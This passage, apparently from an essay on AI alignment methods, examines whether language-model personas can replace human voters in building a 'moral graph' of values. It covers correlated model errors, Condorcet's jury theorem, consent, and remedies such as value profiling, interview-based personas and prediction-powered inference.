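Asking him wins with one direct arrow against two, because it also receives the support that the doctor's lead got from the other values. Nobody has to compare asking him with keeping his hope up. Klingefjord and colleagues liken this to filling an unusual job by asking everybody for the best person they know and following the referrals, instead of holding a general election. The method assumes that wisdom is transitive, so that somebody who finds a second value wiser than a first, and a third wiser than the second, would also find the third wiser than the first. Klingefjord and colleagues think their data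 support this for at least one step and call for more research on the rest.

If the arrow from B to C has 52 per cent support, a simulated electorate can delete it. Asking him then drops from first place to a tie for last, and following the doctor ranks first by a clear margin. This would change what a chatbot does, because in one of the training plans that Klingefjord and colleagues describe, annotators or a language model rate possible replies by how well they follow the highest-ranking value for the context.

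The trial's example of PageRank is a card called "Informed Autonomy". To find participants with relevant experience, a model searched the abortion interviews for people who said they had had an abortion or considered one. It found 60 conversations, which had produced 20 different values. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common, at 22 per cent, or about 13 conversations. As the graph grew to include arrows from more participants, the card climbed to the top of the PageRank ranking, while its rank by direct votes slipped slightly.

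This is what the method is supposed to do, and it's encouraging, but it is one value in one scenario. The paper's abstract says that the process often brings "expert" values to the top, but a single chart can't show that this happens often. The paper also doesn't report how common the card was among everyone else, so it may have been a popular value that experienced women happened to share. The card's rise depended on people without the experience voting for the arrows that led to it. Simulated raters that gave the usual outsider's answer could have stopped it at any of those arrows.

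Using models as voters could also hide cycles in the graph, which are a useful warning that people disagree. Suppose a third of voters rank firmness above curiosity above family harmony, another third rank curiosity above harmony above firmness, and the rest rank harmony above firmness above curiosity. Each value beats one rival by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin, so the arrows form a circle. Klingefjord and colleagues expect such cycles where a conflict is really about power and no balancing value exists. For these cases, they suggest separate personalised models or another method, such as voting. They found one small cycle in the trial and ignored its arrows. If a model gave every persona the same consistent ranking, no cycle could form, and the graph would suggest agreement even where people disagree.

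### Why 500 copies are not 500 voters

The main mathematical argument for trusting large votes is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. If each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of each other, the majority is more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among 15 people is right about 79 per cent of the time, and one among 501 is almost always right.

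The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot doesn't guarantee independence, because voters who never influence each other can still share a cause of error, such as the same misleading witness. Copies of one model share nearly everything, including their training text and post-training. If they always give the same answer and it is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote of 501 copies is also right 60 per cent of the time.

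Most cases lie between perfect independence and perfect agreement. Let r be the correlation between any two votes and v the variance of each vote. The average of n votes has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting these equal gives the number of independent votes that the n correlated ones are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.5, 500 votes are worth 500/250.5, or about 2. At r = 0.1, they are worth about 10. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so even a million votes at r = 0.5 would be worth only 2. Repeating the question measures the model's tendency to say yes very precisely, but it provides little evidence on whether that tendency is correct. Klingefjord and colleagues want an alignment target that improves with every extra participant, and extra copies of a model can't provide this.

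Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people.

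The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent in a simulation with independent voters of the same ability. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9 per cent of the items.

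Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation. Mixing models from different developers did little to help, because models from the same developer made only slightly more similar errors than models from different ones. The most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different developers. The result was almost the same, at 1.99 effective votes, when models chose the better of two chatbot replies, a task slightly closer to a wisdom vote.

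By the same measure, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones across three datasets, so people's errors are also correlated, but less than models' errors. The human figures probably understate the correlation somewhat, because Kohli drew the labels from the pooled answers to each item. That method accounts for items that are hard for everybody, but not for groups of people who tend to make the same mistakes.

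*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem, in which ten open-weight models provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges. Shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training seeds. The paper also shows that when ten judges rate 100 pairs, a test that treats their 1,000 votes as separate observations can reach a different conclusion from one that counts each pair once. The organisers of a synthetic graph would face the same choice when deciding which arrows have enough statistical support.

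An average correlation can also hide what happens on close votes. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that measures like Kohli's may miss information that is valuable only in the few cases where one ballot decides the outcome. In the example of the dying father, 260 of 500 votes were yes, only nine more than a majority requires. A few voters with different evidence could matter greatly there, but they would not matter on a question that everybody answers the same way.

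None of these studies concerns values, so the correlation for wisdom votes is unknown. It may well be high, especially if the same model writes a transition story and votes on it, because whatever made the move seem plausible when the model wrote the story could also make it seem plausible when the model judges it. Human voters in the trial also shared a source of error, since those who judged the same move were responding to GPT-4's account of it. If a story misleads people so much that each is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

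Letting models discuss a question can make their votes more uniform. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues had five models from different developers vote privately on 1,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, then debate for up to five rounds. The models were unanimous on 36 per cent of the dilemmas before debating and on 95 per cent afterwards.

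The researchers measured how strongly each of nine features, such as a victim's age or species, affected the models' choices, and compared the results with human answers from an earlier online experiment. The average gap between models and people was 0.209 for the pooled private votes and 0.315 after the debate. People prefer to save humans over animals, and after debating, the models almost always did so. Starting in the minority multiplied a model's odds of switching by about 27. A version of Qwen began closest to the human answers, with a gap of 0.111, but switched more often than any other model and finished at 0.320.

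The largest gap concerned whether the people in the road were crossing legally. The models' preference there was the opposite of people's, which is strange enough to suggest a coding error. Leaving that feature out lowers the averages to 0.140 and 0.230, so the debate still made things worse. The human answers also came from individuals who hadn't debated, and debate might have moved them too. Even so, it would be risky to expect discussion among models to protect a view that only one of them holds at the start.

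Condorcet's theorem also requires that a correct answer exist independently of the vote, which may not be true for a moral graph. Under the trial's definition, a value can be wiser for one person and not for another, so some votes may have no single correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems are about reaching correct decisions and leave aside people's right to take part in them. Because of that right, a vote can matter even when it adds no information.

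### What participants gain by voting

Taking part also affects the people who vote. In the trial, 70.3 per cent of participants agreed they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2 per cent said they had gained respect for the other participants. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, 71 per cent found that the process clarified their own thinking.

The best-known figure is that 89 per cent of participants thought the outcome fair. The organisers showed each participant her own value next to two neighbours in the finished graph, one that others had voted wiser and one they had voted less wise, and asked whether her value's position was fair. An appendix to the paper describes what seems to be the same figure differently, as the share of people with a losing value who endorsed the winner over their own. That would be much stronger evidence of moral learning than people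 judging the outcome fair.

Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 Americans, in which people voted on one another's short statements about how a chatbot should behave. The moral graph process scored higher on every legitimacy question the researchers considered relevant. These are good results for a fifteen-minute exercise, but they come from paid volunteers who answered immediately afterwards and had not used a chatbot trained on the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall once the graph has consequences that some people dislike.

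Simulated raters could fill in the same questionnaire and would quite possibly agree that they had learned something, but no citizen would know her neighbours' values any better as a result. The organisers could still show the cards and stories to real people to help them learn, but they would then be paying for participants' time without using their votes.

### Consent and representation

In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) object, on grounds that don't depend on accuracy, to replacing human participants with language models. They reviewed sixteen papers, reports and commercial products that consider doing this, including the work by Argyle and colleagues and by Dillion and colleagues. Fourteen mention speed or scale as a reason, eight mention cost, eight mention more diverse data, and six mention protecting participants from harm.

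They accept that these aims can be worthwhile, and that future models may overcome some present faults, such as simulating minority opinions poorly. But they argue that substitution conflicts with representation and inclusion however good the models become. Representing people means acting in their interests and responding when they object or change their minds, and including them means giving them some power over the process. A participant can withhold her data, opt out, express discontent or resist. When a model replaces her, the developers take over some of these powers and others disappear.

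The woman who wanted the "Religious Adherence" card to apply only to Christians achieved little by objecting, but her objection is on record, and she could have walked out. A persona might produce the same objection, but it couldn't withdraw consent, because no particular woman gave any. If organisers simulate 100 women who have considered an abortion, real women in that position may never find out, and so couldn't correct what the personas said on their behalf.

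Replacing people with models also weakens two features that Klingefjord and colleagues consider strengths of the graph. They want people to be able to trace a winning value back to the participants who contributed to it, but a simulated vote can be traced only to a prompt and a model. They also want the graph to be hard for a powerful outsider to manipulate, but whoever controls the model or the prompt can change 500 simulated votes at once, which is easier than swaying a few hundred strangers.

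The argument has little force against using models to try out stories before showing them to people, since nobody claims that such a trial run represents the public. A sample of 500 Americans also leaves out nearly everyone in the country, and the people left out did not consent to be represented by it. But the sampled voters will live with the resulting chatbot, and the organisers can ask them later whether they have changed their minds. Agnew and colleagues accept that people might prefer to hand the work to a model, but say researchers should ask them first.

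### Models propose and people check

One reply to this objection is that models could propose new arrows and let people decide whether to accept them. Klingefjord and colleagues hope the graph might grow this way if AI systems came to reason about values better than people do. Their evidence that people could check the proposals is that participants managed to judge stories about changes they had never made themselves.

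The Meaning Alignment Institute sets three conditions for this to work. The reasoning behind an arrow must be hard to fake, so that a model can't make just any change of values sound like progress. People must be able to check the reasoning. And a long series of sound steps mustn't lead to a biased or bizarre graph.

We can learn little about the first condition from the trial, because nobody tested the stories in reverse. The third condition is harder to meet than it sounds. If people wrongly accept one arrow in twenty and their mistakes are independent, there is only about a 60 per cent chance that every arrow in a chain of ten is sound. If the mistakes share a cause, such as a taste for stories about personal growth, many chains could go wrong in the same direction.

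Having people check the arrows also uses up much of the money that models were supposed to save, since 100 arrows would still need 500 people at the trial's rate. The models would mainly save the work of searching through possible pairs and writing the stories, which GPT-4 already did in 2023. If people checked only 100 of 1,000 proposed arrows and rejected five, there would probably be about 45 more bad ones among the other 900, and nobody would know which. It would make sense to start with the arrows whose removal would change the winning value, like the one from following the doctor to asking the father.

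This arrangement gives people back a veto, but only over what a model has proposed. If no model suggests asking the father how much he wants to know, there is no arrow to approve, and the five people who have nursed the dying never get to make their case. Participants would need to be able to add their own cards and arrows. This would partly meet Agnew and colleagues' call for participants to help set the agenda from the start and then monitor whether their substitutes represent them.

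## Which methods restore minority views?

Organisers who still want models to cast some of the votes need a way to restore the disagreement that models lose. A good method restores the right amount of disagreement (the *dispersion test*), and that disagreement comes from the right people, for the right reasons (the *attribution test*).

A method can pass the dispersion test and still lose the views of a minority group. In the invented vote about the dying father, 80 of the 100 people who had nursed a relative said yes, along with 180 of the other 400. If every persona instead votes at random, with a 52 per cent chance of a yes, about 52 of the carers and 208 of the others will say yes. The total is still about 260 and the variance is right, but the carers are no longer more likely than the others to say yes. Raising the temperature has the same fault, because it makes every persona's vote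 more random, whether or not that persona has a reason to dissent.

### Giving the model values to judge by

Russo and colleagues designed a remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, for the gap they found between models and Reddit commenters. It describes values to the model instead of demographics:

1. Software extracts the values from people's written reasons and counts how often each of 60 values comes up.
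2. For each topic, the researchers estimate how often people cite each value. A setting called α controls how far a topic can depart from the overall frequencies.
3. For a dilemma with 32 human verdicts, the program draws 32 value profiles at random from the topic's frequencies. A profile might contain three values, with weights that add up to 1.
4. The model receives one profile at a time and judges the dilemma by it, giving a verdict and a reason.
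5. The 32 verdicts together make up the simulated distribution.

In the dilemma about the brother's graduate school, the model might condemn the refusal to pay under a profile that stresses family and accept it under one that stresses autonomy. The profiles contain no verdicts, so the model doesn't simply copy the split among human raters.

The average gap between the simulated and human shares of "acceptable" verdicts fell to 8 percentage points, from 22 with the ten-model panel. The paper reports this as a 64.3 per cent improvement. The diversity of values in the reasons, measured by normalised entropy, rose by 13.1 per cent, from 0.46 to 0.52. The figure for people was 0.57. Profiles built from six broad moral concerns did not improve the results, so the detail of the 60 values seems to matter.

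These results look a little too good. The 5-point gap on the most divided dilemmas, down from 31, is smaller than random variation alone should produce. The headline figure also comes from the best of five settings of α, which gave average gaps from 8.0 to 18.2 points. On 300 new dilemmas from the same forum, the gap fell from 24 points to 11, a smaller but more believable gain.

The method does less well on attribution. It draws profiles at random, so no profile belongs to a particular commenter. Russo and colleagues also compare verdicts and values separately, which doesn't show whether each value leads the model to the same verdict it led people to. For example, commenters might mention children's welfare to defend the refusal to pay while the model mentions it to condemn the refusal, and the totals for verdicts and for values could still match.

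Dynamic Moral Profiling also needs people's reasons about the same kind of dilemma, and in this case it had tens of thousands of them. Building a moral graph produces something similar, since every participant makes a values card before voting. Organisers could ask a model to vote as someone who lives by that card, though nobody seems to have tried this.

For cases where a user sees only one answer, Russo and colleagues merged several profiles into a single reply meant to cover the range of reasonable views. People rated these replies 0.35 points more pluralistic on a seven-point scale and preferred them in 51.6 per cent of comparisons. Russo and colleagues call this preference significant. But 100 people compared five pairs each, making 500 comparisons, and 500 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

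### Describing a person in more detail

A persona with six demographic facts fits thousands of people who disagree with each other, so the obvious fix is to tell the model more about the person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer ask 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for roughly two hours each. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and answered them again two weeks later. A model read each person's transcript and answered the survey as that person.

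The study is famous for an accuracy of 85 per cent. As *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) explains, this means the simulated participants reproduced people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. People often misread the figure as the share of correct answers. The team has since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a current Anthropic model. The table's right-hand column divides each score by the participants' own consistency.

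| Source of the prediction | Correct answers | Relative to participants' consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A rater that always gave the most common answer would score 75 per cent on the famous measure without ever voicing a minority view, so an accuracy of 85 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. Still, interviews close half the gap between that rater and the participants' own consistency, and interviews combined with survey answers close two-thirds of it.

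The richer descriptions also do well on both tests. With demographics, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 70 per cent of the human figure, and with interviews and surveys it rose to 87 per cent. To check attribution, Park and colleagues compared each simulated participant with the real one and with a generic simulation given no information about the person. The demographic personas matched the generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and the real person only 61 per cent. With interviews and surveys, they matched the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and the real person 73 per cent. Much of the added disagreement must therefore have been attributed to the people who actually disagreed.

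This is probably the best evidence for any of the remedies, but it comes from one team and one set of participants, and the questions were about opinions in general. Richer descriptions did not help with games played for real money, where the simulations predicted people's choices no better than the average choice did. The accuracy gaps by ideology, education and income shrank, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, which is a concern for a graph with a whole branch about religion.

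The participants also took part in five psychology experiments, and the simulations exaggerated the effects. Relative to the spread of the answers, the typical effect was 8.2 times too large with demographic personas and 4.9 times too large with the richest descriptions. Five experiments are a small sample, but the result may matter for wisdom votes, because those voters also read a text that can sway them. If simulated raters respond to GPT-4's stories several times as strongly as people do, good storytelling will influence a simulated graph even more than a human one.

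Interviews also take a lot of time. Deleting a random 80 per cent of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent, so a 24-minute interview might be enough. That is still longer than the typical participant in the 2023 trial took to write a card and vote. Interviewing someone makes sense only if her simulated version then votes on hundreds of pairs that she would never have time to read.

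Existing survey answers are a cheaper source of detail. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave three open models the demographics of about 600 Taiwanese people and their answers to 28 political questions, and had the models predict the same people's answers to 14 others. The best model was right 52 per cent of the time. Always giving the majority answer scored 47 per cent, and a random forest, a standard statistical method trained on other people's answers to the same questions, scored 58 per cent. The prompts also included the population's overall distribution of answers, so the models started with information that a researcher with a new question wouldn't have.

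For one of these questions, checking only dispersion would have favoured the less accurate method. The question asked people to place themselves on a scale from 0 (independence for Taiwan) to 10 (unification with China). Two of the three language models spread their answers 12 and 24 per cent more widely than people did, but on average the three models were right only 23 per cent of the time. The random forest kept 69 per cent of the human spread but was right 56 per cent of the time.

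### Training on survey answers

Post-training seems to cause much of the loss of disagreement, so further training might repair it. Removing a model's safety training does not repair it. When Ku and colleagues disabled the part of three models that produces refusals, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 6.1 points, and the spread of answers grew in one model and shrank in the other two.

Another approach is to fine-tune a model on survey data to predict either the distribution of a group's answers, as in a 2025 paper by Suh and colleagues that Ku and colleagues cite, or a particular person's answers. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a simulator that is small enough to run on a laptop and was trained on survey data without individual records. On the kinds of opinion survey it had trained on, it put about 6 per cent of answers under the wrong options, the same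 as Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 with a few examples in the prompt. On new questions its error was 4.7 per cent, compared with 3.7 and 3.3 per cent for the two Claude models. Fresh values cards would be new questions, so the specialised training might give no advantage in rating them.

Low errors like these can also hide the loss of minority views. On questions held back from training, the simulator's error was 4.5 per cent, while predicting the national figure, which ignores all group differences, gave an error of only 5.6 per cent. The direction of group differences is more relevant to minorities, and the simulator got it right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics.

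Fine-tuning works much better when the model knows a lot about each person. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, on some participants' answers and tested it on others. It reached 75.2 per cent accuracy when given interviews and surveys, beating the much larger Claude model, but only 62.2 per cent when given demographics. The model can't learn the reasons for a person's opinion from training if her description leaves them out. The researchers also needed human answers to every question they tested, so using this method for a moral graph would mean first collecting real votes on each pair.

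A model can score better on accuracy by removing disagreement. In the money games, the fine-tuned models had smaller errors than the other simulations, but they gave the same answer for nearly everybody.

Shi and Haupt found a similar trade-off with their simulated philosophers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,434 answers from an earlier survey of the profession, using preference training in which the philosopher's real answer was the preferred reply and its opposite the rejected one. Training brought the overall mix of strong and weak links between answers much closer to the human one, reducing a measure of the mismatch by 60 per cent. But the correlation between the model's links and the human ones, compared across question pairs, rose only from 0.06 to 0.08, so the model still largely failed to reproduce which opinions go together.

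Meanwhile, the simulated philosophers agreed even more than before. Variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028, compared with 0.062 for real philosophers, and the number of questions on which they all gave the same answer rose from 7 to 15. Shi and Haupt suggest several causes, including too little data and a training method that favours single "correct" positions. The second explanation fits how preference training works, since they set β, which penalises moving away from the starting model, at only 0.1.

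### Panels of different models

A panel of models with different biases might contain more views than any one model. The ten-model panel in the Reddit study came closest to the commenters, but its gap of 0.22 was barely smaller than the 0.23 of OpenAI's o1 alone. At a temperature of 0, where nearly all the panel's variety comes from differences between models, its gap was 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 that a rater would get by always taking the majority's side.

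Different models also share errors, probably because they learned from much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more overlap among accurate models and among those with the same developer or architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found more overlap among accurate models, but the developer made little difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two chatbot replies more than 90 per cent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

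Adding weaker models makes a panel look more diverse. Six leading models provided as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so many of their dissenting votes were errors. In a wisdom vote, a 7–4 split on such a panel might reflect the difference between strong and weak models rather than a minority view held by any group of people, and a count of effective votes can't distinguish the two.

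Training models on different text might produce more meaningful disagreement. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or sixteen small models, then repeatedly retrained them on their pooled output. The single model predicted real text best at first, but over ten rounds the group of four did best. A similar loop could develop if chatbots trained on a simulated moral graph wrote the text used to train the next generation of raters.

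Hodel and West divided the text at random, so their models represented no particular community. They also measured how well the models predicted text, not how they made moral judgments. To simulate carers' views, an organiser would have to train a model on what carers write. There may not be enough of this writing, and the carers who write may not be typical.

### Correcting models with a small human sample

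All these methods try to make the model's answers more human. Statisticians have a different approach, called *prediction-powered inference*, which accepts that the model is wrong and uses a small human sample to measure by how much. Suppose a model simulates N people, and a random n of them also vote themselves. Write f for the model's answer and y for the human one, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The estimated share of yes votes is:

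estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ [yⱼ − f(xⱼ)]

The first sum gives the model's average prediction for everybody, and the second gives the average correction from the people who voted. For example, the model might predict yes for 80 per cent of 10,000 people and for 80 per cent of the 100 who voted. If only 60 per cent of those 100 voted yes, the estimate is 80 + (60 − 80) = 60 per cent.

In this example the model made no difference, because the 100 people alone would have given 60 per cent. The model helps when the human sample is unrepresentative. If 65 per cent of the 100 had said yes, and the model had predicted 85 per cent for them but 80 per cent for everybody, the estimate would be 80 + (65 − 85) = 60 per cent. This is below 65 per cent because the model's higher prediction for the 100 suggests that they were more favourable than the population.

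How much the model helps depends on whether it assigns the yes votes to the right people. Suppose it says yes for everyone who really votes yes, and for half of those who vote no. The corrections then have a variance of 0.16, compared with 0.24 for the votes themselves, so 100 human votes give as precise an estimate as about 150 would without the model. If the model instead says yes for a random 80 per cent of people, the variance is 0.40 and the 100 votes are worth only 60, so the organisers would do better to ignore the model. Refined versions of the method give the model's answers less weight when they correlate weakly with people's answers.

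A correction that works well for the whole population can still be badly wrong for a small group. Suppose that 5 per cent of people have nursed a dying relative, and that only 10 per cent of these carers would vote to keep the father's hope up, compared with 60 per cent of everyone else. The true figure for the population is then 57.5 per cent. If the model predicts 80 per cent for both groups and the human sample includes no carers, the correction subtracts 20 points, giving 60 per cent. That is close to the true figure for the population, but the same correction also gives 60 per cent for the carers, when their true figure is 10 per cent.

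Small samples often miss small groups. With fifteen random voters per arrow, as in the 2023 trial, a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population would have no voter on nearly half of the arrows. The organisers could recruit extra carers and calculate a separate correction for them, but only if they already knew that nursing experience mattered. The views of people whose insight comes from an experience that no questionnaire asks about would still be lost in the total.

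### Checks that need few human answers

Before paying for human votes, organisers can check the simulated ones for contradictions. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two kinds of check, one for logical consistency and one for agreement with what people who know the subject would expect.

The consistency check tests whether a population's simulated average lies between the averages of its groups, as it must. If simulated men rate a claim's harmfulness at 2 out of 6 and simulated women at 4, the simulated average for everybody can't be 5. The stricter version requires the same mix of groups to explain every answer. For instance, a model might estimate that 80 per cent of carers, 45 per cent of other people and 52 per cent of everybody would accept one arrow, which implies that carers make up 20 per cent of the population. If it estimates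 30, 70 and 38 per cent for another arrow, carers would have to make up 80 per cent, so no single population fits both sets of figures, although each set is possible on its own.

Neumann and colleagues ran the checks on claims that a fact-checker might review, with models answering as men, as women and as an average person. They tested six models on four divisive topics, using four ways of asking for the average, for a total of 96 cases. The average reliably fell between the two groups on at least 80 per cent of the claims in only 12 cases. A single mixture of men and women could explain the answers in only 19 cases.

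Some of these failures may be due to chance. If a model gave men, women and the average person the same range of answers, random variation alone would put the average person's result outside the other two about two-thirds of the time. The newer models did tend to erase gender differences, so the check may partly have detected that fault instead of bad logic.

In the other check, the researchers expected a gender gap on abortion and none on statements such as "A circle is round". None of the nine models met both expectations. Compared with a small human survey, versions of GPT-3.5 often exaggerated gender differences on less divisive topics, while newer models, including GPT-5-mini, understated them on divisive ones.

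No method passed every check. After fine-tuning on human ratings of just 40 claims, GPT-3.5 passed every check of expected differences, but its score on the basic consistency check fell from 44 to 19 per cent. Giving it the human-rated claims most similar to the one it was rating as examples raised that score to 88 per cent, but no single mixture of men and women fitted its answers on any topic.

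For a moral graph, these checks would take almost no effort. They can expose a bad simulation, but as Neumann and colleagues acknowledge, a simulation can pass them and still be wrong. For example, a model's predictions would be consistent but badly wrong if it predicted that every carer would accept the arrow about the dying father, that everyone else would reject it, and that 20 per cent of the population would accept it.
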